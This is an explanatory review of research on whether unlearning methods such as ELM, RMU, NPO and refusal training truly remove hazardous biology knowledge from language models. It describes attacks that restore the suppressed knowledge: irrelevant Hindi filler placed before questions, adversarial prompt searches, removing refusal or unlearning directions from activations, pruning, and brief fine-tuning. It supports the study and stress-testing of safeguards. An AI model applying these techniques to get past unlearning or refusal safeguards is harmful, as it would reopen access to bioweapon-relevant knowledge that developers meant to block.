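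The best of the five attacks raised ELM's biology score from 24% to 38%. The original model scored 70%, so the attack recovered 14 of the 46 percentage points lost, or about 30%, the highest fraction among the eight methods in the study. RMU's score rose from 26% to 34%, a recovery of 18%. Representation rerouting (RR), which trains a model to turn its activations on hazardous text in a direction unrelated to the original one, rose only from 26% to 28%, a recovery of about 5%. Before the attacks, RR and ELM had almost identical unlearning scores, 0.96 and 0.95, so the usual tests did not show that ELM would be much easier to attack.

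A few of ELM's 14 points may not be recovered knowledge. The best attack also lifted the original model from 70% to 75%, which suggests that some of these texts raise any model's test score. Taking the best of five results also slightly inflates the gain. Neither effect is large enough to explain the whole gain.

The 38% is more likely to understate than overstate what prompts can do. Each GCG search computed only 10 to 50 gradients, whereas Gandikota and colleagues ran thousands of steps. The success rates of the five prompt attacks were also strongly correlated across the 65 checkpoints, with pairwise correlations of 0.78 to 0.97, so the attacks don't count as five independent tests. A model that resists one is likely to resist the rest, perhaps for the same reason. Che and colleagues also tried translating the questions and filling the prompt with many examples, but dropped both methods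 because they consistently failed.

### Irrelevant text before the question

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) altered the WMDP biology questions in a few simple ways, without searching for effective prompts, and gave them to models produced by eight unlearning methods. In some versions, they put filler text in English, Latin or Hindi before the question. In others, the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku rewrote the question as a conversation or a poem, removed its technical terms, replaced those terms with variables such as X and Y, or translated it. The researchers assumed an attacker who can see the model's answers and their probabilities but nothing inside the model.

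They tested four ELM models that Bau Lab published and a fifth from Che and colleagues. The table gives accuracy in percent, with each model's most probable letter counted as its answer. The recovered fractions use the original models' scores on plain questions, which Gandikota and colleagues reported for the first four rows and Che and colleagues reported for the last.

| ELM model | Plain question | English filler | Latin filler | Hindi filler | Recovered fraction, Hindi |
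|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 30.2 | 35.2 | 37.8 | 55.1 | 73% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9 | 30.6 | 30.3 | 47.2 | 47% |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.5 | 40.8 | 34.3 | 59.2 | 67% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 33.0 | 39.6 | 35.8 | 53.7 | 54% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from Che and colleagues | 32.5 | 38.7 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 59% |

The 57.3% in the abstract is the accuracy of Zephyr-7B's written answers with the Hindi filler, not a recovered fraction. In the table of written answers, the row for unmodified questions appears to repeat most of the row for Vietnamese translations, so the separate tables of answer probabilities are a safer source for comparing results on unmodified and modified questions. Jang and colleagues also measured a slightly higher score for the original Zephyr-7B, 66.5%, which would lower its recovered fraction from 73% to 69%.

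The gains from Hindi filler range from 18 to 25 points, far more than the standard error of about 1.3 points on each score. They appear in four base models and with ELM adapters of very different sizes. Given the last row, the weakness is unlikely to come from a quirk in Bau Lab's published models, though both groups included Gandikota.

That last row starts at 32.5%, while Che and colleagues report 24% for their best ELM checkpoint. The two studies are only loosely comparable, because Jang and colleagues used the eighth and final checkpoint, which may not be the same one, and their scoring may differ in other ways. Still, the Hindi filler raised the score of an ELM version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 54.7%, well above the 38% that five purpose-built attacks had reached.

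The same filler had little effect on the other methods. RMU's score changed by less than one point on each of the three models that Jang and colleagues tested. Among the other methods in Che and colleagues' collection, the largest rise was about four points, for Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), and every score stayed below 33%. Some of this resistance may be because the models became worse at answering questions in general, since TAR and three of the other methods also scored lower on a short test of general ability. RR and RMU kept more of their general ability, and the filler still had little effect on them.

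Most of the other alterations didn't improve the ELM models' scores. Rewriting the question as a conversation raised Llama-3-8B from 34.5% to 44.4%, but raised the other four ELM models by less than three points. Removing technical terms didn't help, which counts against the idea that ELM merely reacts to particular words in the question. Giving the model five solved examples first didn't help either.

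### Why would Hindi filler work?

The filler can't have taught the model the answers, because it is a placeholder passage about page layout with no biology in it, and the weights stay the same. It also can't steer the model towards the right letter each time, because it has no connection to the correct option in any question. ELM failed on all five models by Łucki and colleagues' criterion, which counts unlearning as failed if someone can recover significant accuracy without changing the weights.

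The ELM version of Zephyr-7B usually answered plain questions with a single letter, as the test requires, but chose the wrong one, so the filler did more than fix badly formatted answers. The RMU version, by contrast, gave a valid letter on only 37% of plain questions. It was right on 39% of those, compared with about 25% of the rest, judging by the probabilities. RMU therefore seems to leave the knowledge behind some questions partly intact, which its low average hides.

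The effect of the Hindi filler does not seem to arise because ELM works only in English. The question after the filler is still in English, and translating the question itself into Hindi left Zephyr-7B at 29.3%, slightly below its score on the original wording. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that they tested ELM only in English.

The Hindi translation is an unreliable test because Zephyr-7B may read Hindi too poorly to answer difficult biology questions even with all its knowledge intact. French and German are probably fairer tests, since models of this kind tend to handle them better, and scores in those languages also stayed around 30%. Che and colleagues' translation attacks failed too. ELM's suppression seems to persist when a question is translated, so the explanation must involve the text that comes before the question.

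Irrelevant text alone isn't enough, because English filler gained only about two to seven points. But the English and Hindi fillers differ in more than language:

- The Hindi passage is longer, and these models typically split Hindi script into more tokens per word than English. The question therefore begins much further into the input.
- The two passages have different content. The English filler is a series of whimsical sentences about cats, forests and campfires, while the Hindi filler describes itself as sample text for designers.

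Jang and colleagues didn't separate these differences. They suggest that how the model splits Hindi into tokens may disrupt the suppression, and leave the question to future work. A cleaner experiment would translate one filler passage into several languages and include English filler with as many tokens as the Hindi version. If the long English filler worked equally well, the choice of language wouldn't matter.

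Length is a plausible cause because ELM's training passages from the forget set are at most 700 characters long, so the hazardous material always comes near the beginning of the input. The erase loss never trains the model to suppress a subject that first appears after a long unrelated passage. The model may therefore not have learned to do so, although nobody has tested this explanation.

Whatever the cause, a shared switch explains the result better than damage to individual facts does. An unrelated passage could keep a switch from reacting, but it shouldn't repair thousands of damaged facts. The probes that Jang and colleagues trained on Zephyr-7B's activations also recovered many more answers when the Hindi text came first, which fits this explanation.

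Between 27% and 53% of the loss didn't return, which is harder to interpret. ELM may have destroyed that knowledge, or the filler may only partly release the suppression. The filler is also long and distracting, which could lower the score even of a model that had never undergone unlearning.

The attack needs no special access, so it would work on a closed model as well as an open one. But Jang and colleagues measured only accuracy on four-option multiple-choice questions. Łucki and colleagues found with RMU that a prompt can restore correct multiple-choice answers without restoring useful prose. ELM models already write more fluently than RMU models, so this gap may be smaller for them, but the Hindi filler results don't cover longer answers.

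### Searches that see the answer

A search for attack prompts can adapt to a model without using its weights. In *REBEL*, Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) had one language model write prompts to use against another. Each round kept the most successful prompts and rewrote them, for up to five rounds and 4,220 prompts per question. They tested this on 100 WMDP biology questions with versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from six unlearning methods, which did not include ELM.

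Improving the prompt raised the success rate from 32% to 93% on a model that had learned to reply "I don't know". But asking the same model repeatedly with an unimproved prompt, up to 1,000 times per question, reached 66%. The rate rose less with other methods, from 25% to 60% for NPO and from 22% to 33% for SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO.

These rates can't be used to estimate how much knowledge survived. The attacking model is given the correct answer, and the search keeps whichever prompt works best for each question, so the attack can succeed by steering the model towards a particular letter. The 93% rate suggests that this happened, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores only about 70% on the full biology set before any unlearning. The attack seems to have produced correct answers to questions that the model couldn't answer even then. Running the same search towards a wrong option would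 show how much of the success comes from steering. If wrong answers were nearly as easy to obtain, the high rate would be little evidence that the knowledge survived.

This objection largely doesn't apply to the prefixes of Łucki and colleagues or the Hindi filler, because the added text isn't fitted to each question's answer. None of these studies reports a search adapted to ELM. Nobody used a search to choose the Hindi passage or tuned its wording or length, so a search over long prefixes might well find a stronger one.

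## If probes find nothing, is the knowledge gone?

A model can work out an answer without giving it, so researchers also use probes to look for answers inside the network. On plain questions, they find almost none in the ELM version of Zephyr-7B. But the model answers many of these questions correctly when Hindi filler text comes before them, so the knowledge must still be in the network.

### Two ways to read an answer from a middle layer

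When Zephyr-7B processes a question, each layer produces a list of 4,096 numbers for every token. A linear probe predicts the correct option from one of these lists, typically the one for the last token, just before the model answers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score for option A, then does the same with separate weights for B, C and D. The option with the highest score is its prediction. Training adjusts the probe's weights, about 16,000 in all, and leaves the language model unchanged.

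Gandikota and colleagues used the same set-up as Li and colleagues had for RMU. They trained a separate probe for each layer on half of the WMDP questions and scored it on the other half. A probe with 16,000 weights could memorise the answers to the 640 or so biology questions in its training half, but it couldn't learn enough biology from them to answer the rest. So if it does well on the other half, the model probably computes which option is right and represents that in a similar way across questions.

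The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no training. A language model's last step converts the final layer's activations into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer, as if the network ended there. This often works because each layer adds to a running total rather than replacing it, so a middle layer can already hold a rough version of the final prediction. Łucki and colleagues used the lens to read correct answers from the original Zephyr-7B at layer 19 of 32. The lens can miss an answer stored in a different format from the final layer's, but a probe can learn that format.

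### What Gandikota and colleagues found

In the ELM version of Zephyr-7B, the probes scored close to chance at every layer, in both biology and cybersecurity. The RMU version gave similar results. The probes scored higher, especially in cybersecurity, on the version trained with Representation Noising (RepNoise), which disrupts activations on harmful text in a different way.

Low probe scores in the first few layers are not evidence of erasure, because the layers before ELM's edit compute exactly what they did in the original model. The relevant scores come from later layers, where the original model's answer becomes readable. Even there, a test on about 640 questions has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the probes could miss a weak signal.

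The other internal evidence is the size of the activations, measured by their norm (the square root of the sum of the squares). It returns to normal by the middle layers in ELM but not in RMU. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that ELM changes the early processing that retrieves facts but lets later layers predict text as usual, and that RMU's lasting disturbance may make the model's text less fluent.

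That plausibly explains why ELM writes better than RMU, but it is weak evidence about what either model knows. Activations with the same norm can have different contents, just as the lists (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have norm 5. A network could therefore have normal norms in its middle layers whether it has lost the facts or is processing the question as if it were about something else.

### The same model with a different input

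Jang and colleagues trained probes on the same ELM model, with and without the Hindi filler before each question. Probe accuracy was high with the filler. For RMU, the probes recovered no meaningful information.

The two studies of ELM are compatible because activations depend on the input as well as the weights. If the original Zephyr-7B were given a cake recipe, a probe would find nothing about viruses in its activations, however much virology its weights encoded. A plain WMDP question is about the right subject, but ELM's edit seems to stop the network from retrieving the answer. The filler changes the input to the edited layers, and the answer then appears in activations that a probe can read.

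A probe measures what a model computes for one kind of input, so it can't show what the same weights would compute for another. The near-chance scores do make it less likely that the model computes the answer to a plain question in a form that a linear probe can read but doesn't output it. Gandikota and colleagues warn that ELM could create a false sense of security if a model retains harmful knowledge that their tests don't detect.

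### Does ELM suppress the answer at the output?

After ELM training, the knowledge seems to survive in the weights, but the activations for a plain question contain little trace of the answer. Jang and colleagues conclude that ELM appears to suppress knowledge "at the output level" without removing it from the model's internal representations. They are right that the knowledge survives, but the suppression probably happens before the output. If ELM acted only at the output, probes should find the answers to plain questions in earlier layers, and Gandikota and colleagues' probes did not. ELM also leaves the last 24 layers of Zephyr-7B unchanged. Later in the same discussion, Jang and colleagues write that suppression occurs mainly at the representation level, which describes ELM better.

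Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that a network's activations can, in principle, hold any amount of information that its output doesn't reveal. For example, if moving the activations in some direction adds the same amount to every token's score, the probabilities don't change, because they depend only on the differences between scores. Information stored along that direction never reaches the output, but a probe could still read it because it has its own weights.

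Refusal training comes closer to this pattern. Łucki and colleagues used the logit lens on three altered versions of Zephyr-7B and reported the best layer for each. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions.

| Version of Zephyr-7B | Ordinary answer | Logit lens, best layer | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | 66.2% | – |
| RMU | 29.9% | 31.8% | 6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 38.6% | 26% |
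| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 48.2% | 56% |

The DPO model often favours the correct letter partway through the network but no longer does by the output. Picking the best layer slightly inflates all these scores. The study's running text gives 56% for DPO instead of 48.2%, but DPO scores highest either way. The order is the same when the questions are formatted as a chat, with 31.7% for RMU, 34.7% for NPO and 50.7% for DPO. Łucki and colleagues did not test ELM.

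### RMU looks clean but is easy to restore

Of the three methods, RMU left the least knowledge that the logit lens could detect, but its effects were the easiest to reverse by other means. Removing certain directions from the model's activations restored all the lost accuracy without changing the weights. The adversarial prefixes also worked best on RMU.

RMU scrambles the activations in an early part of the network, and the later layers have to work with the result. The lens may therefore find no answer because the network never gets far enough to produce one. The weights that would produce it can still be intact. ELM disturbs the early layers differently, but the same reasoning applies to its probe results.

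Internal measurements are still useful as warnings. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) finds a strong correlation between the knowledge left in a model's representations and the success of later attacks, across several unlearning methods and models with up to seven billion weights. If a probe finds the forgotten material, a developer has good reason to expect that an attack could recover it. But a particular model with a low reading may still be vulnerable, as RMU shows.

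### Testing probes on models with known contents

With no never-taught copy of Zephyr-7B for comparison, a probe's verdict on it is hard to check. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, avoided this problem by teaching two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the birthplaces of invented people. Kaleem then compared three kinds of model:

- models that had learned all the facts
- models that had never seen the facts about 48 of the people
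- models that had learned those facts and then unlearned them, with their lower layers frozen so that the facts were certain to remain there.

The comparisons use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen score from one model is higher than one from another, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means a test can't tell the models apart. The models' answers barely distinguished hidden facts from facts never learned (0.51 to 0.58). Linear probes on the last layer did much better, at 0.81 to 0.89, and the logit lens reached 0.88 to 1.00 in the middle layers. So both tools can detect knowledge that a model's answers don't reveal.

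But the probes were less reliable on ordinary unlearning methods. In the RMU version of Qwen3, they named the right city 10% of the time, the same as in a model that had never been taught the facts. Kaleem then fine-tuned the RMU model on half of the forgotten people and tested it on the other half. It improved much more than the never-taught model did, with an AUROC of 0.82. The logit lens also found a partial trace of the facts (0.76) that the probes had missed. For NPO, the probes again found almost nothing. The relearning result was weaker, at 0.58 to 0.61 on Qwen3, which is close to the variation Kaleem saw between never-taught models on other tests.

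These are tiny models with one-word facts, and Kaleem didn't include ELM. In the frozen models, the lower layers still encode the answer and the edited layers above suppress it, so a probe can find the answer before it is suppressed. Kaleem's successful test of probes therefore covers suppression near the output, which is probably not how ELM works.

Kaleem also found that the size of a change in activations is a poor guide to what has changed. An earlier version of the project classed a change as specific to the forgotten facts if activations for those facts moved at least 1.5 times as far as activations for people no model had learned about. On GPT-2, LEACE failed this test, although it is a mathematical edit that removes all linearly readable information about the birthplaces. On Qwen3, a model passed even though 27 of its 28 layers were unchanged and still held the facts. ELM's activation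 norms should also be treated cautiously as evidence of erasure.

A simpler test, measuring the probability of the correct answer, flagged every unlearned model, including those in which the probes found nothing. They all gave the correct answer a far lower probability than a never-taught model did. For RMU on Qwen3, the typical gap was a factor of about 2,400. Ignorance alone would not make the correct answer so improbable. This might be a good test for ELM, whose target also goes beyond a novice's predictions, but it would need a comparison model that had never learned the hazardous biology. A low probability would also reveal only suppression, without showing whether the model still contains the facts.

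### Stronger probes need stronger controls

A probe that only picks a multiple-choice letter may miss knowledge that would show up in a written answer. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore trained decoders that turn a layer's activations into free text. They rewrote the WMDP biology questions without answer options, trained the decoders on 80% of them, and used a language model to grade the answers to the other 20% for hazardous content. They tested four unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B, not including ELM, and recovered substantial content from the hidden layers. They recovered more from the RMU model than from the NPO model, although RMU had done better on the multiple-choice test and on earlier linear probes.

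That is a reason to doubt RMU's clean probe results, but some of the recovered content may come from the decoders. Each decoder starts as a copy of the model's output layer, which for Zephyr-7B has about 131 million weights, about 8,000 times as many as the four-letter probe. Training a decoder on about 1,000 biology answers could teach it which terms tend to go together, and a grader that gives partial credit might reward that. Training the same decoder on a model that had never learned the subject would show how much of the content comes from the decoder.

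Research on image classifiers shows why such a comparison is necessary. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) describes classifiers that had unlearned one category of image, such as aeroplanes. Their accuracy on that category fell to nearly zero, but a linear probe on their activations could still identify the images. A new probe also does fairly well on a classifier that never saw the category, because the features learned from other images are enough to recognise aeroplanes. The probe's success on the first classifiers is therefore not enough to show that their knowledge survived.

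Jang and colleagues' result with the Hindi filler is less open to this objection because the ELM model's own answers also improve, with no probe involved. To learn more about what happens on plain questions, researchers could train a probe on activations with the filler present, where the answer is readable, and then use it on plain questions without retraining. If it still scored near chance, that would strengthen the case that ELM stops the answer from forming. If it scored well, the answer would have been there all along, and the earlier probes would have failed to learn to read it.

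## Can the suppression be removed by editing the network without training?

RMU's suppression can be removed without training or changing the weights. Removing one direction from the activations at each layer restores all the biology accuracy that Zephyr-7B lost under RMU. Researchers do not appear to have published a test of the same edit on ELM. They have tried three other edits on ELM, but it is hard to tell from the reported scores how well each one worked.

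### Refusal and its direction

A layer of Zephyr-7B produces 4,096 numbers for each token, which define a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A model can represent a property of the text by moving this point along a particular direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found that refusal works largely this way in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, 2024).

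"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted the average activation for the harmless ones from the average for the harmful ones, at every layer and several token positions. It then kept the difference that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions. Removing this direction from every layer made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests. The models also refused harmless requests when the direction was added, with one declining to list the benefits of yoga and saying yoga could be dangerous.

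An attacker can also make the change permanent by editing each weight matrix so that it never writes along the direction. This needs neither training nor examples of harmful answers. But the edit didn't always remove refusal completely. The edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 80% of a second set of requests, but to only 23% when the model's default safety instructions came before the request.

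Later research has found more than one direction that controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, finds a different direction for each, and reports that parts of the refusal mechanism remain after a direction is removed. An attack that removes only one direction can therefore fail even if the behaviour depends on only a few.

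### Finding and removing an unlearning direction

An unlearned model may write gibberish or change the subject instead of refusing, so Łucki and colleagues compared two models instead of two kinds of instruction. They gave the original and unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B the same hazardous questions. For each layer, they calculated

r = (mean activation in the unlearned model) − (mean activation in the original model)

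Dividing r by its length gives a direction r̂ of length 1. When the unlearned model then answers a WMDP question, the attack replaces each activation h at that layer with

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

The dot product r̂ · h measures how far h extends along the direction, and the subtraction reduces that to zero. Arditi and colleagues used one direction throughout the network, but Łucki and colleagues calculated a separate one for each layer.

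Suppose activations had only two numbers, and unlearning added the vector (3, 4) to the activation for every hazardous question:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Unlearned model | (5, 5) | (3, 5) |
| Unlearned model, direction removed | (0.8, −0.6) | (−0.48, 0.36) |

The mean activation is (1, 1) in the original model and (4, 5) in the unlearned one, so r = (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). For question 1, h = (5, 5), so r̂ · h = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 and h′ = (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6).

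Applying the same formula to the original activation, (2, 1), also gives (0.8, −0.6), so the attack has completely removed the added vector. It doesn't restore (2, 1), because it also removes the 2 units that the original activation extended along r̂. A network can usually do without one dimension out of 4,096, though losing one out of two is serious.

The method fails if unlearning gives different questions the same activations. Suppose two questions had activations (2, 1) and (−2, 1) in the original model, and unlearning moved both to (0, 1). The mean activation would be the same in both models, so there would be no direction to remove, and no projection could separate the two questions. The attacker would have to intervene at an earlier layer, where their activations still differ.

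Because the attack removes the same direction for every question, it can't supply the answers. Any accuracy it recovers must come from knowledge in the unlearned model's weights.

### Results for RMU, NPO and refusal training

The table gives Łucki and colleagues' results in percent, with recovered fractions in brackets. The original Zephyr-7B scores 64.4% on WMDP biology and 58.1% on MMLU.

| | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal training) |
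|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, before attack | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Biology, directions removed | 64.7 (101%) | 45.1 (45%) | 50.7 (62%) |
| Biology, directions found without the original model | 54.6 (72%) | 49.4 (57%) | 56.1 (77%) |
| Biology, pruned | 54.0 (70%) | 40.4 (31%) | 50.4 (62%) |
| MMLU, before attack | 57.1 | 52.1 | 49.7 |
| MMLU, directions removed | 57.3 | 45.6 | 46.7 |
| MMLU, pruned | 56.5 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

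The attack returns the RMU model's biology score to its original level without reducing its general ability. It works less well on the NPO model and lowers that model's MMLU score by 6.5 points. Part of the NPO model's apparent resistance may therefore be damage from the attack, which could make the model worse at all questions, including hazardous ones.

An attacker who already has the original model has no reason to repair the unlearned one, so the attack in the second row is mainly a way to find out what the weights still contain. The third row is closer to a real threat because its attack doesn't need the original model. It compares the unlearned model's activations on hazardous questions with its activations on harmless material, either Wikipedia text or MMLU questions, and the table shows the better result for each method. This attack recovered more than half the loss in every case,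 though it lowered RMU's MMLU score by about three points. DPO's higher score in this row may not mean much, because the study's appendix also gives 56.1% for DPO with the original model.

In cybersecurity, removing the directions recovered 93% of RMU's smaller loss and 37% of DPO's. It badly damaged the NPO model, whose MMLU score fell to about chance.

RMU's suppression is also concentrated in a few layers. Removing directions only at layers 5, 6 and 7, which RMU had trained, recovered all the biology accuracy, and doing so at layer 7 alone raised the score to 56.7%. For NPO and DPO, removing the direction at any one layer raised the score to 38% at most.

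### Was part of the knowledge really gone?

Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, had earlier tried a simpler attack on the same RMU model. They saw activations suddenly grow just after the layers that RMU had trained, and concluded that the model fills its later layers with "junk" whenever it processes hazardous text. They extracted one junk direction for biology and one for cybersecurity. Removing both throughout the network recovered about 71% of the lost accuracy in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. Łucki and colleagues reported the biology score as 54.2%.

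The repaired model wrote coherent text again but sometimes got facts wrong that the original had got right. Arditi and Chughtai took the remaining gap as a sign of "deep" unlearning. They suggested that RMU had made some neurons that used to help with hazardous questions produce junk instead. Their preliminary experiments on this were inconclusive.

The later result counts against that reading, at least for biology. Using a separate direction for each layer recovered everything, so the missing 29% was due to the limits of the first attack, not a loss of knowledge. Partial recovery from NPO, or from ELM if anyone tests it, could also be due to a limited attack.

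The LessWrong post *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* extends the test to six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, none of them trained with ELM. Removing a direction recovered 57% of the loss for RMU and 61% for ILU-RMU, a variant of RMU. Removing random directions had no significant effect. Removing a direction recovered only 19% for a model trained to reply that it doesn't know, and the post counts no recovery as confirmed for two other methods. The 64% recovery for NPO is hard to interpret because the model wrote incoherent text whatever the question.

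Two further findings in the post bear on what the recovered scores mean:

- Removing the ordinary refusal direction from the ILU-RMU model cut its refusal rate from 98% to 0% but recovered no biology accuracy. In that model, refusal and unlearning seem to be separate mechanisms.
- In a small sample of answers that the attack had changed from wrong to right, the model's written reasoning supported the right answer in only 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for ILU-RMU. But the share was only 60% to 63% even for questions that the models had answered correctly all along, so much of the poor reasoning came from the models and not from the attack.

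### Deleting weights

Pruning removes weights from the network instead of changing its activations directly. Łucki and colleagues scored how much each weight mattered on hazardous text and on MMLU, then deleted those that were important for the first but not for the second. In an unlearned model, those weights are good candidates for causing the suppression, because the model uses them on hazardous subjects and hardly anywhere else.

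Pruning deleted only 0.9% of the RMU model's weights, 2.0% of the NPO model's and 2.4% of the DPO model's. In biology, this recovered between 31% and 70% of the drop in score, with little effect on MMLU. In cybersecurity, it recovered 95% of the drop for RMU but changed the NPO and DPO scores by less than half a point. RMU again seems to add something separate to the network that an attacker can remove.

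### Edits that researchers have tried on ELM

The simplest way to undo ELM is to not load it. Bau Lab distributes its ELM version of Zephyr-7B as a separate adapter file, and without that file the user has the original model. A developer who wanted protection would have to merge the adapter into the weights before publishing them, which is the case where the attacks matter.

Che and colleagues tested three edits of this kind on ELM:

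- **Embedding perturbation** changes the lists of numbers that represent the words of the prompt. It alters only the standard line that introduces the biology questions, and it limits the size of the change. This resembles a search for an adversarial prefix, but the attacker can choose any point in the space instead of only points that correspond to real words.
- **Latent perturbation** makes the same kind of change to the same line, but inside the network, at layer 5.
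- **Pruning** deletes the 15% of weights with the lowest importance, judged by the size of each weight and of the activations that it multiplies. Unlike Łucki and colleagues' version, it doesn't look for weights connected with hazardous subjects.

Finding the two perturbations requires a gradient-based search, but the model's weights stay fixed. Each perturbation, like each of the study's prompt attacks, is the same for all questions.

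Che and colleagues tested six tampering attacks, including two perturbations, pruning and three kinds of fine-tuning, but their summary of results gives each unlearning method's score only under the strongest attack. For ELM, that attack raised the biology score from 24% to 71%, slightly above the original model's 70%. It was probably a form of fine-tuning, which they found especially effective. The 71% is therefore only an upper limit on what the perturbations and pruning achieved, and it doesn't show that any of them fully recovered the original score.

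Across the 65 checkpoints, these three edits tended to work better on models that were also more vulnerable to prompt attacks. Those attacks recovered a larger fraction of the knowledge suppressed by ELM than by any other method in the study, so the edits probably recover some of it too, but the correlation can't determine ELM's score.

None of the main studies of ELM removed a direction from the model's activations. Gandikota and colleagues attacked the model with prompt searches and fine-tuning. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) used adversarial prompts and added passages or solved questions before the test question. Its strongest attack raised the ELM version of Zephyr-7B from 26.6% to 54.1%, a recovery of 70%, though some of the solved questions it tried came from WMDP itself. This is further evidence that ELM leaves knowledge in the weights, but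 it doesn't show whether a single direction suppresses that knowledge.

### Would removing a direction work on ELM?

Without a direct test, we can only infer the answer from how the methods work. RMU is close to an ideal target for this kind of editing because its training pushes activations on all hazardous text towards one fixed vector. It therefore adds much the same vector to the activations for every question, as in the worked example.

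ELM has no such vector. Its loss depends only on next-word probabilities, so training can shift the activations for different questions in different directions. Those shifts would partly cancel in the average, so removing the average shift would leave most of them in place. NPO and DPO also train on output probabilities, and removing directions restored only part of the accuracy lost under those methods.

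On the other hand, ELM's edit to Zephyr-7B is small and confined to layers 4 to 7, much like RMU's. A rank-4 update can change a matrix's output only along four directions, whatever the input. Each of the four edited layers has two matrices that add their output directly to the running total passed to later layers, so the updates to these eight matrices can change the total along at most 32 directions out of 4,096. The updates to the other matrices don't have this limit, because their effects pass through further calculations before they reach the total. Low rank therefore makes it plausible, but doesn't guarantee, that the whole edit acts along a small set of directions. The argument is weaker for Che and colleagues' ELM model, which used rank 64.

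Jang and colleagues' finding about Hindi filler also suggests that ELM suppresses many facts through a shared switch, which might well shift activations in a common direction. Partial recovery seems most likely, perhaps closer to NPO's and DPO's than to RMU's.

The experiment would be easy to run, because the original Zephyr-7B and its ELM version are both public. Researchers would remove one direction per layer, calculated as Łucki and colleagues did, and compare the result with removing random directions. If the biology score rose from about 30% to about 64% while MMLU stayed near 57%, ELM's suppression would be a fixed shift that leaves the knowledge intact. If the score hardly moved, researchers would next remove up to about 32 directions per layer. If that also failed, it would show that the suppression is more complicated than a fixed shift, but not that the knowledge is gone, since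 Hindi filler already recovers 73% of the loss in this model.

Researchers could also use the filler to test the switch more directly, by measuring how far each question's activations extend along ELM's direction with and without Hindi text in front. If the filler works by keeping a switch off, it should shorten that distance, most of all for the questions that the model then gets right.

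## Does brief fine-tuning restore the knowledge, and does the training text matter?

The strongest tampering attack on one ELM model, most likely a form of fine-tuning, fully restored its original biology score. In the ELM paper's test, fine-tuning recovered only about a third of the lost points. The difference probably depends more on how strong each group's attack was than on how well ELM had worked. With other unlearning methods, the training text doesn't need to contain the answers. Fine-tuning on harmless biology papers or ordinary web pages also brings them back.

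### Two results for ELM

Gandikota and colleagues trained an ELM model to predict the forget set, the same texts that ELM had used to suppress the knowledge. Biology accuracy rose from 29.7% to 42.2%, compared with 64.4% for the original model. Cybersecurity accuracy rose from 27.2% to 29.4%, compared with 44.3%. Retraining therefore recovered 36% of the lost accuracy in biology and 13% in cybersecurity. The cybersecurity gain could partly be chance, since the scores before and after retraining each have a standard error of about one point. The researchers conclude that retraining can bring back erased knowledge, "but it is harder".

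They don't say what it is harder than. They report no matching attack on RMU or any other method, so the result can't show how ELM compares. They also leave out how many texts they used, how long they trained, and whether they updated all the weights or only a LoRA adapter. Without those details, 42.2% could be where a long attack stopped making progress or where a short one ended while the score was still rising. They don't report general ability after the attack either. Training a chat model on raw scientific papers can make it worse at multiple-choice questions. If that happened here, 42.2% would understate how much biology knowledge had returned.

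The scores show that the model was Zephyr-7B. Gandikota and colleagues also applied ELM to two much larger models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3-70B, where biology accuracy fell from about 82% to about 33%. But they report no fine-tuning results for either.

Che and colleagues report a far larger recovery on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their strongest tampering attack raised the ELM model's score from 24% to 71%. The original model scores 70% untouched and 71% after its own strongest attack, so the attack left no measurable difference between the unlearned model and the original. The attack recovered 102% of the score lost to unlearning, the highest share for any of the eight methods in the study. The share was 91% for representation rerouting and 70% for RMU.

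That 71% is the best score from six kinds of tampering, three of which involve no training, so fine-tuning may not have produced it. But Che and colleagues also report that fine-tuning recovered more than 30 points for every method that had preserved general ability, including ELM. That is at least 65% of ELM's loss (30 of 46 points), nearly twice the fraction reported in the ELM paper.

### Nine ways to fine-tune a model

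Che and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model in nine ways. The training examples were excerpts of up to 512 tokens from the hazardous biology papers in WMDP's forget set, the harmless biology papers in its retain set, and Wikitext. A step is one update to the model's weights, computed from a batch of examples.

| Weights trained | Training text | Examples | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Hazardous biology | 400 | 25 |
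| All | Hazardous biology | 64 | 16 |
| All | Harmless biology | 64 | 2 |
| All | Harmless biology | 64 | 1 |
| LoRA | Hazardous biology | 400 | 50 |
| LoRA | Harmless biology | 400 | 50 |
| LoRA | Hazardous biology | 64 | 16 |
| LoRA | Harmless biology | 64 | 16 |
| LoRA | Wikitext | 400 | 50 |

The three LoRA attacks with 400 examples differ only in their training text, so they give the fairest comparison between the sources. The attacks that trained all the weights are less useful because those on hazardous text also ran longer. The 71% for ELM is the highest result from any attack, so it doesn't show which text produced it.

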